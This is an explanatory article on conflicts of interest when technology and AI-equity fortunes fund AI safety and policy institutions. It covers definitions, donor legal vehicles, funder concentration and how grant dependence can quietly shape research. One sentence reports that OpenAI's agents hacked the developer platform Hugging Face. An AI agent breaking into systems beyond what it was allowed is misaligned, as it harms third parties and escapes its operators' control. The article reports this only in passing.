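# Conflicts of interest when technology wealth funds AI safety and AI policy institutions

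## What is a conflict of interest, and how does it arise when technology wealth funds AI policy?

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI policy work advises governments on what rules, if any, such systems need. Most organisations that do this work earn little from customers and live on grants. Much of the grant money comes from technology wealth, which means fortunes made in technology companies, whether or not those companies build AI. Some donors also hold AI equity, which means shares or other ownership stakes in frontier AI companies. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general models. An institute with such a donor has what doctors, lawyers and civil servants have long called a conflict of interest, because its findings could cost the donor a great deal of money.

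### The standard definition

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products. In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The definition appears in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* and builds on work that the political theorist Dennis Thompson published in 1993.

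The primary interest is the purpose of the professional role, such as the patient's welfare for a doctor or sound advice for a policy analyst. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of them are legitimate. A think tank has to pay its staff, for example. They become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, but the committee added that money is not necessarily more corrupting.

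The third element is the conflict itself, which is a feature of the situation and exists whether or not it distorts anyone's judgement. People often confuse it with bias, which is the distortion. An analyst who writes a scrupulously fair paper about a donor's company still had a conflict of interest. Bias can also occur without a conflict, as when a volunteer with no financial ties misreads evidence out of conviction.

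Not every hard choice is a conflict of interest, either. An evaluator, an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety practices, might discover a dangerous flaw after promising the company confidentiality. Its duty to warn then conflicts with its duty to keep its promise. The committee calls this a conflict of obligation, because both duties are primary.

The National Academies give several reasons to consider people's financial interests, though those accused of a conflict often say that only their work should be judged. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct someone's motives, and trying to do so would be intrusive. Many people who rely on a judgement cannot assess it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage has occurred. This last reason is stronger in AI policy than in medicine, because a drug trial can measure outcomes in patients, while advice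 on how to regulate models that nobody has built yet may go untested for years.

A conflict of interest is not in itself corruption, according to the OECD's (2003) guidelines for public officials. Where a private interest has in fact compromised an official's duty, the OECD calls it misconduct, abuse of office or, in some cases, corruption. The Institute of Medicine's committee made the same distinction, reasoning that such offences call for quite different procedures from conflicts of interest.

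The OECD and the Institute of Medicine disagree about how to treat apparent conflicts. The OECD distinguishes an actual conflict, in which a private interest could improperly influence an official, from an apparent one, in which it only looks as though it could. For example, an official has an apparent conflict if everyone believes she still owns shares that she sold last year. A potential conflict is one that would arise if the official took on certain duties. The Institute of Medicine's committee wanted to drop the contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts. It feared that people would take "actual" to mean that money had already influenced someone's judgment, and would dismiss everything else as mere perception. It also feared that a loose idea of appearances would let uninformed critics accuse people who had acted properly.

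The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the OECD's "actual" conflict is also only a risk. For AI institutions, the important issue is how they use the word "perceived". A think tank that admits to a "perceived" conflict over a donor's AI shares usually has a real one under both the OECD's definition and the committee's.

Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, rejects the complaint that the term lacks an agreed definition, pointing out that law and public policy settled on a clear meaning long ago. Even so, machine learning researchers were slow to adopt the term. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, found an explicit conflict of interest statement in only three of more than ten thousand conference papers from 2015 to 2019.

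### When the institution has the conflict

An organisation as a whole can also have a conflict of interest. *Institutional Conflicts of Interest*, another chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 2009 report, describes conflicts that arise when an institution's own finances, or those of its senior officials, put its main purposes at risk. A university may hold shares in a company whose product its researchers are testing. A professional society may take a company's grant to write treatment guidelines. A dean who owns a large stake in a company may favour it when allocating posts and laboratory space.

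Institutional conflicts are harder to police than individual ones. A researcher's conflict can usually be reviewed by someone higher up who gains nothing from it, but when the institution has the conflict, its leaders' own reputation and tenure may depend on bringing money in. The Institute of Medicine therefore wanted the governing board to take charge of oversight. Medical schools had been slow to act. In a survey by their US association, only 38 percent of those that replied had a policy covering the institution's own financial interests.

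A related body of theory uses the word corruption even for influences that break no law. In *Institutional Corruption Defined*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2013) compares an institution to a compass and the influence to a nearby magnet, which pulls the needle away from north although nobody has tampered with the compass. He defines institutional corruption as a systemic and strategic influence, legal and perhaps even ethical by current standards, that diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens the public's trust in it. Lessig does not conclude that such influence should always be stopped, because its benefits may outweigh its harms.

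Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, adds that this kind of corruption benefits the institution while undermining it, and that the people involved need no corrupt motive. Scholars have applied the idea to universities and think tanks as well as legislatures. The philosopher Seumas Miller, whose work Thompson reviews, disagrees. He holds that institutional corruption typically requires someone who knew, or should have known, what they were doing, and would call the rest "corrosion". The dispute is partly about terminology, but it affects how an institution should be judged. On Miller's view, an institution full of honest people has little to answer for, while Thompson and Lessig's view implies that their honesty is little reassurance and that the structure of the budget needs examining.

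### Who receives the money

Technology wealth reaches several kinds of organisation in AI policy, and they owe their publics different things.

- Think tanks publish policy analysis and brief officials, who expect advice on the merits.
- University centres do research and teach, and owe their readers and students an unslanted account of the evidence.
- Government fellowships pay for experts to work for a time inside legislatures and agencies. A fellow owes the public the same duty as the permanent official at the next desk, while the salary comes from outside.
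- Journalism programmes pay reporters or newsrooms to cover AI.
- Advocacy groups campaign for particular laws. Nobody expects neutrality from them, so their conflict takes another form: the funder's interests may diverge from the cause that the group's supporters joined.
- Evaluators owe an accurate verdict to everyone who relies on it. An embedded evaluator has staff inside the AI company with access close to that of an employee.

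### The legal vehicles

Whether a reader can find out who funded a paper depends on the legal form the donor used to give the money. US law offers donors five main forms, and their disclosure requirements differ widely.

The private foundation is the most transparent. It is a charity that usually has one person, family or company behind it. It must publish its grants, and the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* confirms that, unlike most other exempt organisations, it must also disclose its contributors' names to the public. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes other rules for foundations. A foundation must pay out at least 5 percent of its assets a year and may not lobby. It generally may not keep more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, though it has five years, sometimes ten, to sell a larger holding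 that it received as a gift. Other rules favour diversification, but the 20 percent ceiling does not limit how much of a foundation's wealth can be in one company, so a foundation can own a small share of an AI company and still depend heavily on its share price.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends grants, which the sponsor almost always makes. The sponsor publishes a single list of recipients for all its accounts, so nobody outside can match a grant to a donor. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of Charitable Giving and Donor Advised Funds* notes that the law sets no minimum payout. A private foundation can also route its own money through a donor-advised fund, in which case it reports a grant to the sponsor and not the final recipient's name.

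Some donors may use donor-advised funds deliberately to conceal their giving. In *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, Flannery and Mittendorf (2025) examined the tax returns that US charities filed electronically from 2020 to 2022. Sponsors of donor-advised funds supported politically engaged charities, meaning those that lobby or have affiliates in electoral politics, at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other givers. The difference was larger among sponsors that received more of their revenue from private foundations, which must disclose the grants they make directly to charities. This pattern is consistent with a desire for secrecy but does not prove it, because the returns do not record why anyone gave.

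Some donors use a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business form, for philanthropy. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose one in 2015 when they pledged 99 percent of their Facebook shares. An LLC can make grants, invest in companies and lobby. It doesn't have to give away a minimum amount each year or publish its grants or finances, although the ordinary lobbying and campaign finance laws still apply. Its owners give up the charitable tax deduction for what they put in, but they keep full control, and according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, no law stops them from taking the money back.

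The 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is the usual form for advocacy. It may lobby without limit and may take part in election campaigns as long as that is not its primary activity. The public does not learn who its donors are, and since May 2020 the IRS does not routinely learn this either. According to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors' Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020), these groups now report the size of each large contribution but keep the donors' names in their own files in case the IRS examines them.

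A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates, but may not give money to the candidates themselves. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), naming each one who gives more than $200 in a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* cautions that the original source of the money may not be disclosed. If a 501(c)(4) group gives the money, the report names the group. Super PACs exist partly because a federal appeals court applied a much narrower idea of corruption than Thompson's. According to the FEC's summary, the court held that contributions to groups that only spend independently of candidates "cannot corrupt or create the appearance of corruption".

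A think tank that is a public charity reports its large donors to the tax authority, but Flannery and Mittendorf note that the public copy typically omits their names. Unless the think tank chooses to publish the names, a reader has to search the donors' own filings, which may list only a donor-advised fund.

### Three distances between a fortune and AI

Even a full list of donors would not show how much each stands to gain or lose from the work. Some fortunes include no AI stake, some are technology fortunes that also include AI equity, and some consist of AI equity.

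Suppose a donor worth $10 billion gives a think tank $6 million over three years to study whether the law should require outside tests of frontier models before release. Suppose also that such a law would lower the value of frontier AI companies by 5 percent. These figures are invented.

| The donor's fortune | AI equity held | Donor's loss if the law passes |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll software, since sold, with the proceeds in government bonds | None | None |
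| Technology shares, a tenth of them in a frontier AI company | $1 billion | $50 million |
| A founder's shares in a frontier AI company | $10 billion | $500 million |

The think tank has a conflict of interest in every row, because it would like another grant when this one runs out and the donor may hold strong views about AI. With the payroll fortune, that is the only source of conflict. In the second row, the donor also has a financial stake in the answer worth more than eight times the grant, and the think tank's staff can work that out without being told. There is a parallel in global health. Madureira Lima and Galea (2018), in *Corporate practices and health*, report that the Gates Foundation's endowment held shares in McDonald's and Coca-Cola while the foundation gave low priority to the chronic diseases linked to such products. They argue that the holding deserves attention but do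 not show that it caused the low priority.

In the third row, the stake is ten times larger again, and the donor's capacity to give now rises and falls with one company's share price, so the think tank's future income does too. If the donor gave shares and the think tank kept them, the think tank would own AI equity itself, which is the Institute of Medicine's standard example of an institutional conflict.

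A conflict of interest does not show which way the advice will lean. Testing rules might hurt a frontier AI company, or they might raise its value by keeping out smaller rivals who cannot afford the tests. A founder may also sincerely want strict rules while expecting to lose money from them. That would be a good reason to doubt that the funding pulls advice towards leniency, but the conflict would remain because it does not depend on the donor's motives.

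The National Academies judge how serious a conflict is by its size, how long and close the relationship is, how much discretion the recipient has, how far the consequences spread and who holds the recipient to account. Policy researchers have wide discretion because no standard method dictates their conclusions the way a trial protocol constrains a drug test. This makes their conflicts more serious. The committee would still permit some conflicts where the expected benefits exceed the risks. This matters in AI policy, where some studies might not be done without a conflicted grant.

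The terms of the grant also matter. The invented grant is earmarked funding, which the recipient may spend only on a purpose the donor has named. Core funding, also called general support, is money the recipient may spend as it sees fit. With core funding, the think tank could have decided for itself whether testing rules were the right subject, though it would still have had to think about renewal. Agenda capture occurs when a funder's priorities largely determine which problems an institution or a whole field works on. It can occur even when no paper contains a false statement, because it affects which questions researchers study.

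## Who pays for AI safety and AI policy work, and how concentrated is the money?

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few technology fortunes, the largest of which came from Facebook. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the field back to a small group of private donors and to organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Donors with stakes in AI companies are not new to the field. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who then became DeepMind's first investor.

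### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants and advises donors. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started in 2011. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its 2025 giving totaled over $1 billion across causes including global health and farm animal welfare. Other donors supplied more than $200 million of that. The organization's grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

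The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, compares what the main funders give to AI safety. Many of its numbers are best guesses from public information. The two right-hand columns below use its figures.

| Funder | Source of the money | AI equity | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Good Ventures (Facebook) | Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake, now in an undisclosed nonprofit | $400 million | $1 billion |
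| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | Varies by donor | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn (Skype) | Tallinn led a $124 million Anthropic funding round in 2021 | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Google) | Any shares they still own in Google's parent, which owns Google DeepMind | $10 million | $20 million |
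| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | About 26% of OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | Anthropic shares | Nearly all of the pledged money | No total available | No total available |

The 2026 figures are much less certain than those for 2025. The Longview figure assumes that growth in the first half of the year continues through the second. For Coefficient, the staff post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* also forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, but the chief executive had warned in a letter two months earlier that AI giving might not increase dramatically. The sum is also hard to fit into Coefficient's budget. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. About half of that is for global health charities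 recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Another $1 billion for AI would leave nothing for animal welfare or pandemic preparedness.

Some funders outside this circle also own AI equity. Omidyar Network, the investment and giving arm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, funds work on responsible technology. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that its head approached Anthropic about buying shares. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the Pew Charitable Trusts, whose fortune came from oil, support the evaluator METR, and that the US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme with Open Philanthropy, the largest private donor.

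The bulletin covers only part of AI policy. Campos and Schiff distinguish the field of extreme AI risk from AI ethics, which deals with issues such as bias, transparency and job loss and has its own donors. A funder can therefore dominate AI safety funding while providing a much smaller share of the money for AI policy as a whole.

### The Anthropic stake and Holden Karnofsky

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, the New York Times reported that the stake from this investment would be worth billions of dollars. A spokesman told the newspaper that Moskovitz and Tuna had transferred the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. He declined to name the nonprofit. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*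 (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces much of the newspaper's story.

The nonprofit may be Good Ventures, another foundation or some other kind of charity. Its identity matters because the transfer changes who has the conflict of interest without necessarily removing it. According to their spokesman, the couple no longer stand to get richer, but the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise. If it also funds AI safety groups, those groups have an indirect interest in the share price. If the nonprofit is a private foundation, its tax return for 2025 could identify it, because private foundations must list their investments.

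Moskovitz has publicly called for Anthropic and its rivals to slow down, and a slowdown would probably cost the nonprofit money. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". His statements make it less likely that the stake has softened his views on AI, but they are little evidence of how a grantee feels about criticising a company its donor invested in.

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025 to work on safety strategy, Fortune (2025) reported. He later led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer, which covers AI, discloses that Coefficient is its primary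 funder.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job has influenced Coefficient's grants. Its claim that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence goes further than its evidence supports, because a funder can have internal recusal rules that outsiders never see. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and does not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with its main donors' early investment in Anthropic and its co-founder's marriage to Anthropic's president.

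Personal ties are common in such a small field. In his letter, Berger praises the growth of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient has funded since 2019. He discloses in a footnote that his wife joined the MATS staff in December.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge is not legally binding and names no recipients. Early in 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. In November, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put it at $112 billion at the offer price. The estimate almost tripled because the company's valuation had risen.

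Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of equity. It offered to donate three shares for each one an early employee gave, on up to half of the employee's equity, and one share for each one a later employee gave, on up to a quarter. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard reports that Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds. If employees use these opaque accounts widely, a think tank's readers may never learn how much of its income came from Anthropic shares. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund.

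### Ransohoff's $37 billion estimate

*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) gives the most widely quoted forecast of how much all this could add up to. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, calls the forecast "napkin math" and adds up three pools of wealth using company valuations from May 2026.

| Pool | Calculation | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | About $220 billion |
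| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a $900 billion company | About $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An earlier estimate of $20–40 billion, raised to reflect a higher valuation | About $60 billion |

The total is about $370 billion. Ransohoff assumes the owners will want to spend 10% of it each year, or $37 billion. If the valuations doubled and the spending rate rose to 15%, annual spending would be around $100 billion. She warns that spending could also be much lower if the companies do poorly or the donors are cautious.

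The payout rate is the weakest assumption. Ransohoff defends it by citing average annual payouts of 5–9% for foundations and 20–25% for donor-advised funds. However, *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (Arcot, 2026) cites research showing that 17 of the 40 largest US foundations averaged less than 5% over five years. Bridgespan (2024) cites a median payout of 9% across donor-advised fund accounts. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes Nick Allardice, head of the charity GiveDirectly, as saying that the ultra-wealthy give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $4.4 billion a year.

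The OpenAI Foundation's plans also suggest that spending will be well below 10% of assets. The foundation holds well over half of the assets in the estimate, and at 10% it would spend $22 billion a year. TNW reports that it plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, or about half a percent of its assets. A new foundation may take years to build up its grantmaking, and its shares are not yet easy to sell, but the gap is still large.

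Ransohoff's estimate also covers every cause, from malaria to housing, and only part of the money will reach AI safety or policy. Two figures give a rough guide to the size of that part. By the bulletin's estimate, about a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's 2026 spending will go to AI safety, and AI grants made up around two-fifths of Coefficient's giving in 2025. If the new donors gave a share within that range, AI safety would receive between $9 billion and $15 billion a year at Ransohoff's payout rate, and between $1.1 billion and $1.8 billion at Allardice's. The funders in the bulletin gave a total of about $554 million in 2025, so even Allardice's more sceptical rate would at least triple the field's income if the new money came on top of existing grants.

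Transformer expects Anthropic's employees to favour evaluators, technical research and what it calls pragmatic governance, and says groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, are unlikely to get much of their money. The guess is reasonable given the employees' social circle and financial interests, but most of the grants that could confirm it have not yet been made.

### How to measure concentration

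The simplest measure of concentration is the top funder's share of all the money, but it doesn't reflect how the rest is divided. If the top funder gives 40%, a grantee that falls out with it is better off with several other large donors than with dozens of tiny ones.

A second measure takes account of every funder. It squares each one's share of the total and adds up the results. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to study competition between companies. Consider an invented field with five funders that supply 40%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 10% of the money:

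0.40² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.255

The index would be 1 with a single funder and 0.25 with four equal ones. This field's index is 0.255, so it is about as concentrated as a field with four equal funders.

The bulletin's figures for 2025 show far higher concentration. Coefficient's $400 million is 72% of the total, and the index is 0.54, equivalent to fewer than two equal funders. For 2026, Coefficient's expected share falls to 56% and the index to 0.38, mainly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give much more.

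These results contradict the claim in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* that Coefficient supplies "roughly 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding" for AI safety. The article bases this figure on $336 million in grants since 2017, but later describes the same sum as Coefficient's total giving to all causes since 2011. That total cannot be right, because Coefficient's letter reports more than three times as much in 2025 alone.

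The bulletin may also leave out donors, count some grants twice or include Coefficient grants only loosely connected to AI. But Coefficient's share would still be about 50% if only its $157 million for technical safety research were counted and every other funder's total stayed the same.

As another check, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety. Coefficient's 2025 grants would be more than half of even the higher figure, although the total probably grew from 2024 to 2025.

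A share of 30–40% would be plausible with a broader definition of the field. The total would then have to be between $1 billion and $1.3 billion, with $400 million from Coefficient, and government institutes and AI companies' own safety teams might account for the rest. But a company's internal research budget is no alternative to Coefficient for an independent think tank looking for a grant. Among philanthropic funders, Coefficient very probably supplied more than half of the money in 2025.

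Coefficient acknowledges that it and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and wants others to correct its blind spots. Many of its grantees try to get most of their income elsewhere. This can limit their growth, because a group that won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures may have to raise a dollar elsewhere before it can accept another from Good Ventures. Coefficient also notes that conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative donors, and that some of these groups may not suit Good Ventures.

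Counting organisations can also make the funding look more diverse than it is. Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that started in 2026, appears in the bulletin as a separate funder, but its initial money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety donors, so a grantee that has lost favour with Coefficient's staff may struggle to get money from those donors too. Coefficient has few such staff, and the post about hiring grantmakers estimates that a new recruit would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million.

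### When safety budgets follow AI share prices

New donors make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but those whose wealth is in AI equity also make it more dependent on the AI industry. Suppose a foundation has a $10 billion endowment, holds 60% of it in AI equity, and pays out 10% a year. If AI shares halve, the endowment falls to $7 billion and the yearly payout falls from $1 billion to $700 million.

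A grantee that loses a grant can normally approach another donor, but here the other donors may have lost money for the same reason. Having ten funders offers little protection if all ten own shares in the same two companies. Neither the top funder's share of funding nor the index measures this risk.

If a law reduced the value of AI shares by 5%, the hypothetical foundation's endowment would lose $300 million and its grantees would lose $30 million a year. Some of those grantees may be advising the government on whether to pass the law.

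TNW calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations" and warns that the money would shrink just when the need for scrutiny grew. That would be true if share prices fell because a serious accident frightened investors. But if they fell because AI turned out to be less capable than investors had hoped, some of the risks would shrink too.

AI safety work already lost a large source of funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss at about $32 million a year in grants. Because FTX was a fraud, some charities faced demands to return its money. Jeff Kaufman, a charity director whom Transformer interviewed, points out that nobody could reclaim gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares if the shares later crashed. However, the charities could not count on further gifts.

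Expected wealth is already affecting budgets. Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, citing "growing expectations of future giving from Good Ventures and other funders", as quoted in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Coefficient calls the increase a one-off, which limits the damage if the money doesn't arrive. An AI safety group that hires permanent staff on the same expectations would be more exposed.

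Foundations can reduce the risk by selling AI shares and holding other assets, or by saving in good years to maintain grants in bad ones. But donors who expect AI to transform the economy may not want to sell. Transformer reports that would-be buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell their shares.

### Berger's case for acting before government

Berger argues that philanthropy should pay for AI safety because governments move too slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. He told Smith in an interview that government AI safety institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere have struggled to keep staff. Philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators can later hire the people it has trained. He also thinks philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical argument but no voting majority or paying customers.

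Berger's main example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger says this capacity would not exist without philanthropy. The claim is credible because Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when few other donors were interested.

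Coefficient admits it was slow to recognise that more capable AI had made technical safety research more productive. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been funding this work in the meantime. That experience supports Berger's argument for acting before government, but it also supports having several independent funders. Berger appears to agree. In a public discussion that Pollard quotes, he said he did not expect Coefficient "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role" as the new money arrives.

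## How can a donor shape an institution without giving it orders?

Donors can influence AI safety and AI policy groups without telling them what to write. They decide which groups get started and which subjects attract money, and staff can guess which findings might put their next grant at risk. Each kind of influence would leave traces an outsider could look for, though most of these also have innocent explanations.

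### Choosing which organisations exist

A new policy institute usually has no customers and no endowment, so it needs a donor before it can hire anyone. By choosing which applicant to fund, a donor affects what officials will hear for years, even without speaking to any applicant again. If donors were using this power to protect AI companies, groups that want binding limits on those companies would close, or fail to open, more often than equally competent groups with milder aims.

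The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, may be an example. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic Ventures each turned down an application from the centre, which stopped operating in mid-2025. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy praised the centre's policy thinking but doubted its political skills. It added that money for lobbying groups was scarce, partly because gifts to them get less favourable tax treatment.

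That may be the full explanation, but a funder that wanted to spare AI companies from regulation could have sent the same letter. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team handled Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, has said that most guesses he hears about why it declined a grant are wrong. Outsiders cannot check, because AI safety funders seldom explain a refusal in detail.

### Choosing topics

Donors also steer existing institutes through earmarked funding and calls for proposals on a named subject. One sign of this would be institutes taking up a subject soon after a large funder announced an interest in it and dropping it soon after the funder left, with no change in the evidence. Researchers could test this by comparing what groups published before and after Good Ventures, Coefficient's main donor, stopped funding them around 2024.

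Muehlhauser's account shows how much a large funder's judgement affects the make-up of a field. He says most of the AI money went to training people and basic research, with less for campaigns for particular policies, because his team was unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them. The head of the Center for AI Policy estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He also counted the funders' grantmaking staff, found about four people with research backgrounds for every political advocate, and suspected that grantmakers favour work that resembles their own. Muehlhauser's reasoning would lead to the same imbalance even without that favouritism.

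Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. In late 2024, Muehlhauser replied to critics that other donors were willing to fund such work, but there were too few promising groups. One critic answered that founders avoid an area once they learn that the largest donor won't fund it. If so, the largest donor is partly responsible for the shortage of groups, even if smaller donors are willing to fund them.

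### Grantmakers from one circle

The head of the Center for AI Policy also complained that AI safety grantmakers come from one narrow circle. In 2025 he looked up the staff of the same five funders and found no AI safety grantmaker who had previously made grants at a traditional foundation. A typical grantmaker had done AI safety research and then worked for organisations in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where their money and effort will help others most.

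He also objected to their methods. In his previous job, which involved grants for homelessness services, independent judges scored every application against published criteria. He found nothing comparable among AI safety funders. Staff at the Long-Term Future Fund score applications from −5 to +5, but without shared scoring criteria. One of the fund's managers wrongly told him that no functional fund has formal criteria; several foundations publish theirs.

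He had an obvious grievance, because these funders had refused his own group. His census also measured experience, which is different from bias. But if the staff of five funders learned to judge applications in the same places, a group that one of them rejects for its outlook will probably fail with the others, so the five offer fewer independent chances than their number suggests. Donors to a malaria charity can eventually correct a shared mistake by counting cases, but donors to AI policy may wait decades to learn whether a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

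Written criteria would let outsiders see what a funder rewards. They would not by themselves broaden who gets funded, because the people who already choose the grants could write their preferences into the scoring.

### What a critical report costs

An institute that survives on grants has to think about renewal. Suppose one funder supplies 60% of its budget, and the staff believe that a report criticising an AI company would raise the chance of non-renewal by 10 percentage points. The expected cost of publishing is the funder's share multiplied by the added risk:

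0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06

For an institute that spends $5 million a year, this is $300,000, or 6% of the budget. Nobody has made a threat, and the funder may not know about the report.

If the funder supplied only 10% of the budget, the expected cost would fall to 1%. Having many donors therefore protects an institute, but only if they decide separately. If the main funder's departure led donors who supply another 20% of the budget to leave as well, perhaps because they take advice from the same staff, the expected cost would rise to 8%.

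An average loss of 6% of income also understates the director's risk. The institute will lose either nothing or 60%, and losing 60% at once could close it. A cautious director might pay far more than 6% of the budget to avoid that risk, and the easiest way to avoid it is to soften the report.

The 10 points in this calculation represent what the staff believe, which may have little to do with what the funder intends. Muehlhauser has publicly called the safety precautions of frontier AI companies inadequate and said specific reckless behaviour deserves criticism. Such statements lower the expected cost only if grantees believe them and the speaker controls the money. Open Philanthropy recommended grants, while Good Ventures and other donors decided whether to fund them. One critic thought Open Philanthropy tolerated criticism of itself fairly well, but public criticism of Good Ventures or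 Moskovitz could hurt a group's chances. The critic was guessing, but grantees who share that belief will act on it.

People who censor themselves in this way would say things privately that they don't publish. Their institute might also treat its donor's company more gently than that company's rivals. Comparing published reports would be a better test than asking directors whether a donor has ever interfered, because most could truthfully answer no.

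The model also applies in reverse to a funder who is worried about AI. An alarming report might make renewal 10 percentage points more likely, and would then be worth 6% of the budget to the institute. Opponents of AI regulation make roughly this accusation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes social media users who accuse people warning about AI of running a paid influence campaign, in some versions to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying the accusation for their own purposes, but concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to get warnings about AI in front of the public, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Johnston runs The Midas Project, a group that criticises AI companies, so he has an interest in this argument too.

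### Colleagues and friends

A critic can lose friends and job prospects as well as money. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. An analyst who criticises the company may therefore be criticising former colleagues, friends or a future employer. The family ties between Coefficient, Anthropic and grantees are further examples of these personal connections.

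People also move from funders to companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining the funder in 2019 and later leading the team that investigated the main beliefs behind its choice of causes, including when powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He then left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, and stressed that he spoke only for himself. This is ordinary courtesy to an old and a new employer, and nothing suggests that either changed the text, but readers who see only the final version of such a document can't tell what its author decided to leave out.

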